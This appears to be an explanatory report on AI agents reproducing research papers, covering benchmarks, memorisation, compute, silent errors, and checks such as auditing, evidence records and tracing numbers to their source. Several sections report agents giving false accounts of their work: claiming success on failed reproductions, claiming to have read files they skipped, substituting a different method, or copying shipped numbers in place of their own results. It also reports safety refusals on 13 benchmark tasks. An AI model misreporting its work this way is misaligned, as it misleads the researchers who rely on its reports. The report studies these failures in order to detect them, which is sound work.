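| Model | Code-Dev, average score | PaperBenchX, average score | PaperBenchX, fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% | 46.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 55.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% | 58.0% | 11.8% |

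The drop from the second column of scores to the third comes entirely from the change in scoring rule, because both columns describe the same work. It makes up 47% to 60% of each model's total drop. The drop from the first column to the second combines all the other differences, which are the fields, the judges, and the requirement that the program run and produce evidence.

The three models scored between 64% and 72% on modelling, the part of PaperBenchX most similar to what Code-Dev grades. Those scores are 17 to 29 points below the models' Code-Dev scores, even before counting any points lost in validation. So the need to produce results isn't the only reason PaperBenchX is harder.

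The order of the three models also reverses. Qwen3.8-Max is first on Code-Dev but last of the three on PaperBenchX, where it placed seventh out of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol judges PaperBenchX and might favour its own work, but it ranked Fable 5 above itself. A difference of a few points near the top of Code-Dev seems to be a poor predictor of which model will do better on a harder test.

### Stronger models

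Model strength matters when everything else stays the same. In PaperBenchX, average scores ranged from 27.5% for Tencent's HY3 to 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and the share of tasks fully reproduced ranged from 2.2% to 14.0%. On FrontierCS 2, only five of the 20 models on the December leaderboard passed more than 11 tasks.

A better model does not always complete more reproductions. In RECLAIM, the strongest agent's average audit score was 1.7 times that of the weakest. On the retraining papers, the share of runs with at least a partial success ranged from 27% for the weakest agent to 70% for Muse Spark 1.2, but the share with a full reproduction ranged only from 15% to 27%. Stronger models got further more often, but many of their runs then missed the target number.

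DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of RECLAIM's strongest agent, fully reproduced 7.5% of the tasks in PaperBenchX, and GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced nearly twice as many. If a leading model had a similar advantage on RECLAIM, it would succeed on roughly 25% of the papers without code. This is little more than a guess, because the two benchmarks cover very different fields.

Wu and colleagues ran the GPT models in Codex and the other eight models in Claude Code, so the scores reflect both the model and the harness. Claude Fable 5 refused 13 of the 93 tasks because of safety rules. The system passed those tasks to Claude Opus 5, a weaker model on this benchmark, so Fable 5's score includes Opus 5's work.

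### Old papers and memorisation

A model may do well on an old paper because the authors' code was in its training data. PaperBench is especially vulnerable because its papers are from ICML 2024 and the models that now score around 90% came out two years later. The rules keep the agent from opening the authors' repository during the test, but they don't affect what the model learned in training.

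Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in RECLAIM. All four models are newer than the papers, and a fix that a model has memorised counts as a success. The risk is lowest for papers whose authors never released code, and these papers also have the lowest success rate. Memorisation on the other papers could explain the difference, but so could the fact that running existing code is easier than writing it.

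Some other results suggest that memorisation is not the main explanation. Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max are both much newer than the PaperBench papers, but their scores differ by 28 points. The age of the papers can't explain that gap, although the newer model may have had more training on them or on similar tasks. Success rates were also high in the ReproBridge tests, which used papers from ICML 2026, but there the agents had access to the code and didn't need to remember it.

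FrontierCS 2 is less vulnerable to memorization because the agent has to beat the authors' code. On the video task, a perfect copy from memory would fail because it would take as long as the authors' code, and the limit is 96% of that time. Remembering the original could still give an agent a good starting point.

The effect on reproduction rates is therefore uncertain. A direct test would compare a model's success on papers published before and after its training cutoff, matched for artifacts and difficulty. None of these benchmarks makes that comparison. RECLAIM could supply the newer papers, since its selection process can be repeated on each year's conferences.

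Keeping tasks private also helps, but only partly. Wu and colleagues published 12 of their 93 tasks and kept the rest hidden. This prevents models from learning the hidden rubrics, but the papers behind the tasks are public.

### Field

In PaperBenchX, scores varied more by field than by model. Averaged over all ten models, they ranged from 34.1% for radio-frequency filters to 84.3% for computational materials science, a gap of 50 points. The gap between the best and worst models was 32 points. The 93 tasks are spread over 12 fields, or about eight per field, so a few unusually hard or easy tasks could shift a field's average.

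The materials science result also shows that agents don't always do badly outside machine learning. The average score was 84.3%, close to the best Code-Dev scores, even though it includes weak models and the PaperBenchX programs had to run.

In some of the harder fields, the agent must model a physical object in software and choose how to simulate it. A small mistake in an antenna's shape or in where the signal enters can produce a simulation that runs without errors but models the wrong antenna. In one task on a component that passes light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. In another task, on a compact antenna for wideband signals, it scored 27.4% after 464 turns, while Fable 5 scored 28.9% after 159.

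FrontierCS 2 covers 13 areas of computer science, including databases, security and robotics. Its 58% is much higher than the best result in PaperBenchX, despite the strict pass rule. One likely reason is that the agent in FrontierCS 2 starts with a working repository and gets a score for every version it submits. In PaperBenchX, the agent has to build the experiment itself and decide whether the results are good enough.

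### Compute, early stopping and cost

More computing time would not have made most of the failed runs in RECLAIM succeed, because the agents left most of their allowance unused. Failed runs used 29% of it on average. Across all 400 attempts, agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available, or 18%. This overall figure is lower than the 29% average because agents used the smallest share of the largest allowances. On the 12 papers with 96 hours each, they used about six hours per attempt and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

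Salunkhe and colleagues estimated that the 100 experiments needed about 1,154 H100-hours in total and gave each agent 2,552, more than twice that. The agents used only 472 on average, less than half of the estimated need. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most, about 670. Unless the estimates are far too high, many agents stopped without running the full experiment.

The agents might still have failed if they had kept going. Nobody tested this by making them continue, and an agent that has misunderstood the method can work for any number of hours without succeeding. Papers that need more computing may also be harder in other ways, since they more often require a full training run. In PaperBenchX, longer sessions did not go with better scores. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns and scored 58.2%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 turns and scored 45.5%.

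Agents also stop early on tasks other than implementing research papers. Salunkhe and colleagues point to MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program by observing its behaviour. On this benchmark, 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half its token budget, and agents tended to submit once they passed the tests they could see. A paper comes with no such tests, so unless the agent writes its own, it has even less evidence that its work is unfinished.

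A tight limit can still cause failures. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, a set of tasks based on papers from the Nature journals, with a four-hour limit on each task. A lack of time or budget explained 24.4% of the failed runs. In FrontierCS 2, the best model depends on the budget. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads when the budget per run is very small, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads at the highest budgets.

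The 396 RECLAIM runs that started cost a total of $4,835, or $12.21 each. Because most of them failed, the cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. These figures include model use and computing time, but not the audit. Computing time, which Salunkhe and colleagues priced at $2 per H100-hour, made up 78% of the total, so the models cost less than $3 per run.

Leading models cost more, roughly $17 to $40 per task for the top models on FrontierCS 2, according to Faisal. If the model cost $30 and the computing time were the same as in RECLAIM, an attempt would cost about $40, and the agent would have to succeed about 60% of the time to match $66 per reproduction. Running more of the experiments to the end would raise the computing cost, so the agent would need to succeed more often.

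## Silent errors and the checks that catch them

A failed attempt on a RECLAIM paper costs about $12, which isn't much if someone knows it failed. Crashes and missing packages are obvious because the program stops and prints an error. A silent error is a mistake that leaves the code running and the output plausible, so the agent may report a wrong number as a success. A researcher may then build on that number, or give up on a good method because a faulty copy of it performed badly.

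Code that runs is often wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to recalculate figures from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. In the weakest of four set-ups, 46 of the 71 programs that ran (65%) gave a wrong answer. Of those 46, 39 were wrong because they selected the wrong slice of the data. Even in the best set-up, 18 of the 87 programs that ran (21%) were wrong.

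Fixing crashes can turn visible failures into silent ones. In one set-up, the agent received diagnostics when its program failed and could try again. It repaired 20 programs this way. All of them ran, but only 14 gave the right answer.

*PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics papers, describes a similar weakness. In one task, the agent's scripts finished without an error but produced no output. Agents almost never traced a result like this back to its cause. They usually accepted it as valid, and in the worst cases they made something up.

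### What went wrong in 400 attempts

For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and label its main outcome. In the table, the stronger agents are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, and the weaker ones are Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Each pair made 200 attempts.

| Main outcome | All | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 | 23 | 49 |
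| Ran a faithful experiment that missed the target | 76 | 23 | 53 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it | 63 | 43 | 20 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Measured the wrong released artifact | 38 | 17 | 21 |
| Repeated a number shipped with the code | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| Got stuck on installation | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 | 6 | 7 |
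| No label | 28 | 12 | 16 |

The first row has 72 runs, although the auditor confirmed 73, because one confirmed run carries the wrong-artifact label.

In 68 attempts, the failure was obvious because the agent had no result. In another 156, the agent rebuilt something without checking it, measured the wrong thing, or copied a number from a file. Some of the resulting numbers were so far from the target that they were obviously wrong, but there was no error message. Another 76 runs were faithful but missed the target. Their failure was visible, though it is often unclear whether the agent, the hardware or the paper was at fault.

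Stronger agents mainly reduce obvious failures. Installation problems and early failures fell from 44 in the weaker pair to 11 in the stronger pair. Unchecked rebuilds fell from 43 to 20. Wrong experiments fell from 27 to 19, which could be chance. Wrong artifacts did not become rarer, and copied numbers were too rare (five and four) to show a trend. Altogether, the obvious failures fell by 64% and the 156 others by only 30%, so a larger share of the stronger pair's mistakes would be easy to miss.

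These results come from only four agents, so some of the pattern may be specific to particular models. MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2 account for 28 of the 38 wrong-artifact runs. An agent that gets further also has more chances to measure the wrong thing.

One of the wrong experiments came from a faulty setting. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, had to test a route-planning method with an option called MVDF switched off. The paper's script treated any text after the option's name as "true", including the word "False", so the option stayed on. The agent ran the script with the option set to on and to off, got 2.8574% each time, and correctly diagnosed the bug. One step later, it wrote that it was running the version without MVDF, and it later reported 2.86% as a successful reproduction of the 3.25% target. The paper lists 2.86% as the result with MVDF on.

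Other substitutions were more deliberate. Muse Spark 1.2 had to rebuild a new training rule with no released code. Its version barely learned, reaching about 12% accuracy, so the agent switched to a standard optimiser. The new run reached 89.26%, above the target of 79.01%, and the agent reported that it had reproduced the paper's result. The auditor disqualified the run because the agent had tested the kind of method the paper argues against.

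An agent can also easily measure the wrong artifact by accident. For seven papers, the released model card or settings file gives a different setting from the paper. For another, the newest version of the repository loads a later model than the paper describes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected the mismatch and installed an older release, but an agent that downloaded the latest code would have measured the later model without warning.

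Copying numbers is a less innocent error. Typically, the agent runs the right experiment but misses the target, then finds a better number in a file that came with the code and reports that instead.

### How far to trust an agent's report

The agents in RECLAIM claimed 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed 73 across all their runs, so at most 57% of the claims were correct. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor confirmed 10, so at most 23% of its claims were correct. The auditor also makes mistakes, but probably too few to explain the difference of 33 for MiniMax-M2.7.

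DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, underreported its successes. It reported 19 and the auditor confirmed 27, so at least eight went unreported. Some of these may be runs without a readable verdict from the agent, since 41 of the 400 attempts had none. Still, simply discounting an agent's report won't correct it, because both the size and direction of the error depend on the model.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, where an agent says it has finished a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. The study compares agents' closing statements with the contents of the databases the agents were supposed to change.

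| Setting | Share of failures that agents presented as successes |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 48% |
| Telecom customer service | 3% |
| Personal apps, coding agents | 75.8% |

The figure for the telecom tasks may be low because a simulated customer could check the result independently, but this was the only setting with such a check. The 75.8% comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and covers only agents that sometimes reported failure. Among the newer models in the customer service tasks, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's longer reasoning didn't help because it contained arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

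These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a claim of success is true, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the customer service tasks, agents succeeded 8,146 times and falsely claimed success 616 times. If they announced all their real successes, about 93% of their claims were true. MiniMax-M2.7 presented at least 33 of its 90 failed RECLAIM attempts (37%) as successes, a lower rate than in the airline tasks. Its claims were still much less reliable because it had so few real successes. Reports of success therefore deserve the most suspicion on the hardest papers.

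Asking another model to read the session record is a poor way to catch silent errors. Advani tested five language models as judges and measured how well they told false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges relied on confident closing language, which false successes also contain. A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of the sessions for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, half of the classifier's alarms were false, and it was less accurate on a new kind of task. None of the tasks were scientific work, so the exact rates may not carry over to reproducing research.

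Newer models also misreport routine work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files that fitted easily within their memory. Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the skipped files.

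Claude Fable 5 read everything in 47 of 100 reviews, more than any of the others, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the remaining 53. This matters for reproduction, which starts with reading a paper, its appendices and often a repository. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

### One silent error in numbers

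Suppose a paper reports 80.0% accuracy on a test set of 1,000 images. With the usual tolerance of 5% of the reported figure, any result between 76.0% and 84.0% passes. The agent rebuilds the method, but a fault lowers the model's true accuracy to 75.0%. True accuracy is the share of images the model would classify correctly given an unlimited supply of new ones.

Late in training, when accuracy has levelled off, the agent saves 20 checkpoints, or copies of the model's weights. It should pick the one that does best on a separate validation set, then measure that one on the test set. Its script instead measures all 20 on the test set and keeps the highest score. Three of the checkpoints might look like this:

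| Checkpoint | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 76.1% | 74.8% |
| 15 | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| 18 | 74.9% | 75.3% |

The correct script would select checkpoint 12 and report 74.8%, which fails, but the faulty script selects checkpoint 15 and reports 76.4%, which passes. The two scripts may differ only in the name of the column they sort by.

The size of the boost depends on how much test scores vary by chance. For a true accuracy p and n test images, the standard deviation is

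σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

The highest of 20 scores is then, on average, about

p + 1.87 σ √(1 − ρ)

The largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is where the factor 1.87 comes from. The correlation ρ accounts for checkpoints from the same run getting many of the same images wrong. If their scores were unrelated (ρ = 0), the best would average 77.6%. With a more realistic ρ of 0.75, it would average 76.3%. An unbiased measurement would pass about 25% of the time, and the best of 20 about 60%.

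Checkpoint 15 scores 76.4% on the test set but would average 75.0% on new test images, and only testing on new images would reveal the overestimate. The agent trained a real model with the paper's method, used the correct test set and copied nothing. Anyone who loads the checkpoint and measures it again on the same test set will get exactly 76.4%.

Choosing a checkpoint on the test set usually raises the score only slightly. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares the two ways of choosing a checkpoint for a classifier that detects harmful text. On five of six tests, choosing on the test set raised the score by less than 1%. On the sixth, where the classifier did poorly, the score rose from 0.288 to 0.307, or 6.5%. The error will therefore mostly affect results close to the edge of the tolerance.

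*LeakBench* (2026) tests agents that build models to predict patients' outcomes. The agents often chose variables that hospitals record only after the moment of prediction, a mistake known as leakage. One agent's model scored 0.28 with the leaked information but only 0.14 without it. In another test, on real hospital data, leakage raised one accuracy measure by 0.38 and another by only 0.07, so the choice of measure can almost hide the problem.

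Automated research systems have also selected results using test data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that go from an idea to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both chose which experiments to report using a score that took test results into account, though neither trained on the test data. They favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were weak.

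*Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) recommends restricting what the agent can do during the search and certifying the final choice on data that was not used to make it. The second defence would catch the faulty checkpoint script, but only if someone sets that data aside before the agent starts. It would not catch a fault that affects both sets of data equally, such as a wrong formula for accuracy.

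### Checking a part before running the whole

Papers usually contain more numbers than the main result, and an agent can use them to test its code in stages. An agent rebuilding SharpZO, a prompt-tuning method, can first check that plain CLIP reaches the published 47.60% on EuroSAT. If its data loader swaps the red and blue channels, the score will probably be too low before any tuning starts, and the agent will know to look for the bug in the images rather than in the evolutionary search.

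MiniMax-M2.7 ignored this kind of warning. Its target was 65.9%, and the paper gave 61.4% for the baseline, the simpler method that the new one improves on. The agent's baseline reached only 54.21%, so something basic was already wrong. The agent kept building on the same code and ended at 40.82%.

In RECLAIM's successful runs, agents that had to rebuild a component checked it against a number in the paper before spending computing time on it. The check may not be why they succeeded, because an agent careful enough to do it is probably careful in other ways. Agents did a short trial run in 62% of successful runs (45 of 73) and 49% of failed ones (148 of 299), so a trial run is a weaker sign of success. Trial runs are good at exposing crashes, but they expose a wrong number only if the agent has something to compare it with.

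When a paper gives no intermediate numbers to check against, the agent can switch a component off and see whether the results change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this for a paper on LayerNorm Scaling, a change to language model architecture. The released script converted the option's name to lower case and then compared it with a name in capitals, so it never switched the method on. Before training, the agent fixed the comparison and confirmed that the model's outputs now differed from the ordinary version's. The same test exposed the MVDF bug, where Qwen3.6-27B got identical results with the option on and off.

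These checks are more useful when done early. In a robotics task, two incompatible software packages silently corrupted the training data during conversion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found that the converted actions no longer reproduced the expert's movements, but by then it had trained on them and used 233 of its 300 rounds.

A component can pass its check even when the agent has run the wrong experiment. In a task on detecting objects in images, the authors' scoring program ran out of memory, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a replacement. The replacement gave exactly the same results as the standard program on 3,000 images, and it gave the published 46.3% on the full set. But the task was to train the model, and the agent, which had evaluated the model the authors released, got 4 out of 10.

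Component checks also miss faults in parts that have no published number to compare against. Measuring plain CLIP would not reveal a wrong value of ρ, the setting that guides SharpZO's search, because plain CLIP doesn't use it. A correct baseline would also not reveal the faulty checkpoint script if the agent chose the baseline's checkpoint properly.

### Tracing a number to its source

Every reported number should be traceable to a command, the code and settings it used, and a saved output. RECLAIM's auditor traces numbers this way, which is more reliable than judging an agent's account of what it did.

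Reading the log can reveal errors that simpler checks miss. In one MiniMax-M2.7 run, the program crashed because it couldn't write to a folder, but the command still returned the code for success. The agent had passed the output to a second program that saved the log, and the code came from that program. MiniMax-M2.7 read the log, found the error and fixed it. It then measured 39% against a target of about 46% and reported the shortfall.

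Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help a language model find methodological faults such as data leakage and selective reporting. When the model saw only the finished paper, its yes-or-no verdicts were right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, they were right 74% of the time, so about one in four was still wrong.

Reading the code can also expose mistakes that leave no trace in the results. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of data analysis projects. The AI reviewers found several problems that the human reviewers had not raised:

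- code that ran without error but calculated the wrong quantity
- data in reverse chronological order
- a setting of 365 periods a year for stock market data, which has about 252 trading days
- results in the report that didn't match the output of the code

Tracing works best for catching copied numbers and wrong artifacts, because in those cases the number came from the wrong place. It works less well when the log accurately records a wrong calculation. In the checkpoint example, the log correctly shows that checkpoint 15 scored 76.4% on the test set. An auditor has to ask why the agent chose that checkpoint, and can find the answer only in the line of code that selected it.

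### Repeating the run

A single run can hit or miss the target by luck, and repeated runs show how much the results vary by chance. Muse Spark 1.2 trained a model five times for a paper with a target of 98.89 and got results between 98.88 and 98.92. With so little variation, the match is unlikely to be luck.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove they are correct. Before those five runs, Muse Spark 1.2 had found that the paper's training script accepted a setting called gamma but never passed it to the model, so the model would have trained with 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.9. Without the repair, the five runs would probably have agreed just as closely on the result for the wrong setting.

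The same applies to the faulty checkpoint script. If the agent trains the model five times and picks the best test score each time, the expected average is still 76.3%, but the result now has a small margin of error, which makes it look more trustworthy.

Starting a new session may not help either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines coding agents that fix software bugs. When an agent silently failed a task, its wrong fixes were nearly identical from run to run because it misread the problem the same way each time.

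A second model can sometimes help catch silent errors. GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where either did, because the obvious reading of the problem pointed away from the real fix. But 16 tasks misled only one of the four models in the study, and on those a second model could have revealed the error. If two models rebuild the same paper and get different results, probably at least one made a mistake or they filled a gap in the paper differently. Matching results can still be wrong, since both models may have made the same wrong guess.

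### Refusing to finish without evidence

An agent can skip any of these checks and declare the work finished. The workflow that Hans and Bilionis designed for Codex makes this harder. The agent lists the paper's claims as separate targets and works on one at a time. It can mark target j as matched only when it has a complete evidence record

Eⱼ = (ŷⱼ, Rⱼ, Pⱼ, Cⱼ, Gⱼ)

Here ŷⱼ is the agent's result and Rⱼ is the record of the run that produced it. Pⱼ links the result to the code, the settings, the random seed and the passages in the paper that justify the method. Cⱼ is the comparison with the published result, and Gⱼ is the location of the agent's result in the final report.

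A separate program checks these records. It rejects any result without a recorded run and compares digital fingerprints of the agent's figures with those of the paper's figures to catch direct copies. The agent can't mark the project as complete until every target has matched and the report exists. If it stops early, an automatic prompt tells it to reopen the project and continue, up to ten times.

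Hans and Bilionis tested the workflow on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, worked through each paper three times without the paper's original code. All 12 runs finished, taking 1.2 to 13 hours each, and all 158 targets matched.

The runs varied much more than this perfect score suggests. Three attempts to recover the same coefficient of an equation had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. Hans and Bilionis also compared 39 numerical results with fixed error limits based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Two exceeded their limits. One solution had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and one coefficient had an error of 16.4% against 10%.

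Both had still counted as matched, because the agent writes its own acceptance rule for each target. It must write the rule before judging the result, so it can't change the rule to fit, but it can set a loose one from the start. The rules also varied between runs. For one paper, the three runs used the same type of rule for only five of 11 claims. In some cases, one run required a number to agree and another required only a similar pattern.

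The agent also decides what counts as a target. For one paper, two runs listed eight targets and the third listed 25, mainly because it split a figure into its panels. The workflow tells the agent to look for omitted claims at the end, but it won't require evidence for a claim the agent misses both times. A complete record can also document a wrong calculation. For example, the faulty checkpoint script would produce a real run, a seed, a settings file and a comparison within the tolerance.

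It is unclear how much the workflow improved the results, because Hans and Bilionis did not run the same agent without it. The papers date from 2016 to 2023, and three of them introduced well-known methods, so GPT-5.4's training data probably included code for them.

An outsider could set the tolerances before the run, as RECLAIM does for its pinned results. That would have stopped the two inaccurate results from counting as matches. Tolerances are harder to set for claims without a single number, such as the shape of a distribution or the path of a simulated system. For those, someone who understands the paper still has to decide in advance what would count as a failure.

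## Telling the agent's mistake from the paper's

When an agent runs the right experiment and honestly reports that it didn't reproduce the published number, the fault may lie in the agent's code, the paper's description of the method, the code released with the paper, or the claim itself. The published finding is wrong only in the last case.

Changing one thing at a time separates these causes. Say an agent rebuilds SharpZO, the prompt-tuning method with a published accuracy of 79.42%, and gets 71.5%. The next step is to run the authors' code on the same machine. If that reaches about 79%, the problem is in the agent's program or in the text it worked from. Replacing parts of the agent's program with the authors' versions, one by one, shows which part causes the drop. The agent made the mistake if the paper specifies that part and the agent built something else, but the description is at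 fault if it omits the part or gets it wrong.

If the released code also stops at 71.5%, the investigator has to check the software versions and data, try other random seeds, and then correct any place where the code departs from the paper. Other users may already have reported the fault on the repository's issue page. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses such reports to find obstacles to reproduction. If the corrected code reaches 79%, the released code was faulty. If full-scale runs of code that matches the paper keep falling short, the paper's claim is in doubt.

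### Tracing errors when the results are known to hold

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, ruled out most of these possibilities by using 48 economics and political science papers already classified as fully reproducible by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of social science research. The original code for these papers produces the published numbers, so if an agent doesn't reproduce them, the cause must lie outside that code.

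One language model first writes a description of each paper's methods without the results, and another empties the results tables. The agent receives the description, the empty tables and the original data, and writes a Python program to fill in each table. It can't open the paper or the authors' code, because in early trials agents that could see the results often copied them. An ordinary program then compares the new tables with the published ones, cell by cell.

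The best combination was GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Of the coefficients it produced, 91% had the same sign as the original, and more than 80% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval. Always guessing "positive" would have matched the sign 68% of the time. The best agents reproduced over 60% of the tables to within 20% on average. They still missed many results that people had already reproduced.

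To explain the misses, an agent compares the authors' program with the new one and finds the lines that differ. A second model then traces the information from the authors' code to the paper, the extracted description, and finally the agent's program, and attributes the error to the step where the information was lost or changed. Suppose the authors' code drops everyone under 18. If the paper doesn't mention this, the error is in the paper. If the paper mentions it but the extracted description doesn't, the error is in the extraction. If the agent had the instruction and ignored it, the error is the agent's. Missing data has its own category.

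The papers caused the largest share of the differences, mostly by describing their methods too vaguely. The agents' own errors came second, and were a fairly small part of the total for the strongest agents. Three cases show how small a missing detail can be.

| Detail missing from the paper | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT-5.4 in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| The number that stands for Democrats in the data | Assumed 100, which was wrong | Assumed 200, which was right |
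| The answer codes that indicate support for Democrats | Assumed A1 and A2, which was wrong | Assumed A4 and A5, which was right |
| The type of F-statistic | Used a Python library's default | Rebuilt the version that the authors' software reports |

The same gap in the paper counts as a paper-caused error for Claude but not for GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4 guessed correctly. The tally therefore depends on the agent as well as the papers, and on what a competent reader should know. An economist might recognise which F-statistic the authors meant, and would then blame the agent for using the wrong one.

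Some misses came from the comparison program rather than the agent or the paper. When Kohler and colleagues looked informally at the largest differences, most came from units the program didn't convert, such as a table in dollars and a dataset in cents. Differences can also arise by chance. When they ran two agents three times each on 20 papers, more than 80% of the tables stayed within one letter grade, but about half of the individual coefficients differed between runs by a statistically significant amount. An investigation based on a single run may therefore explain a difference that wouldn't appear in the next one.

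### When the paper and the code disagree

Few machine learning papers come with an independent check of this kind, so auditors often start by comparing the text with the code. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) defines a paper-code discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method described in the paper and the one in its code. The code may do something different, include an important step the paper omits, or lack a step the paper describes. The definition excludes bugs, default settings a user can change to match the paper, and routine details such as adding a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.

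In one of their examples, the authors adjust a layer's output f with the formula σ ∘ f + μ, where the network learns σ and μ. The code passes both through a function that keeps them between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink each value and add a small positive amount, while the paper's formula can also enlarge a value or subtract from it. If the published number came from this code, rerunning the code would reproduce it, but an agent that correctly implements the paper's formula might not.

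Discrepancies like this can have innocent causes. One person may write the paper and another the code, authors simplify formulas to make them readable, and changes to the code don't always reach the manuscript.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code from GitHub issues and published reproduction reports, and had GPT-5 create 543 more by altering working code. They gave 22 models the papers with their code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 46.7% of the real ones. Models had particular trouble with steps that the paper omits, where no sentence conflicts with the code.

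Those scores are probably out of date. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors automated checkers find in papers that evaluate public policies. The share found by the best checker rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, with Codex 5.6 Sol setting the top score in July 2026. Each paper in that test had a single error, so the result doesn't give a current score for SciCoQA, but it suggests that newer models would find far more than half there.

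False alarms matter more for anyone who wants to accuse an author. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a test on papers and code written by AI agents, in which a checker that only read the code found most of the inconsistent repositories but also flagged many sound ones. Running the experiments as well gave a better balance between catching inconsistencies and avoiding false alarms. A checker can also report mismatches that are real but irrelevant. *Dude* (2026) gives the example of code that stores a model's numbers in a compressed 8-bit format. Failing to mention this would be a serious omission in a paper on compression but would hardly matter in one on a new classification architecture. The Dude system therefore filters out mismatches that have little to do with the paper's contribution.

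In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues show that careful reading can keep false alarms low. Their system, AuditOwl, inspected 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the conference, 87 of which had code it could retrieve. An agent compared each paper's claims with its repository, and a second pass tried to refute each finding. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Each finding cites specific places in the paper and the code, and about half come with a small program that tests the finding.

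Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged two of them (1.7%) incorrect. Incorrect and trivial findings together made up 10%. Because the sample is small, the true rate of incorrect findings could be as high as about 6%, which is still low for an automated audit. The check doesn't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed.

A correct finding also doesn't mean the paper's result is wrong. Most of AuditOwl's findings concerned incomplete code or mismatches between code and text, though it also found bugs and serious methodological problems. Only 8% of the papers had code that it could locate for every result it traced. Readers can't check a table from the repository if the script that produced it is missing, but the numbers may still be right.

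### Running the top papers of a conference

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published a review of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of the conference's submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin), describes the review. SAI's system downloads the code, models and data, sets up the environment, runs the experiments and compares the output with the authors' claims.

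SAI completed 105 reproductions. It confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 of them and more than 80% in only eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The share above 80% is 7.6% or 8.7%, depending on which total is right.

Neither figure means that more than 90% of the papers are wrong. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims confirmed, but the unconfirmed claims include those whose experiments SAI never ran, stopped early or couldn't fit on its hardware. Excluding these raises the median to 42–50%, so a large part of the shortfall reflects the reviewer's resources. Other causes include missing files, incomplete instructions, broken dependencies and results that didn't match. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

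SAI left experiments out because of their cost. It estimated that a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper at Google Cloud's public prices. It would cost more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive one. RECLAIM avoids these costs by testing only one cheap experiment per paper.

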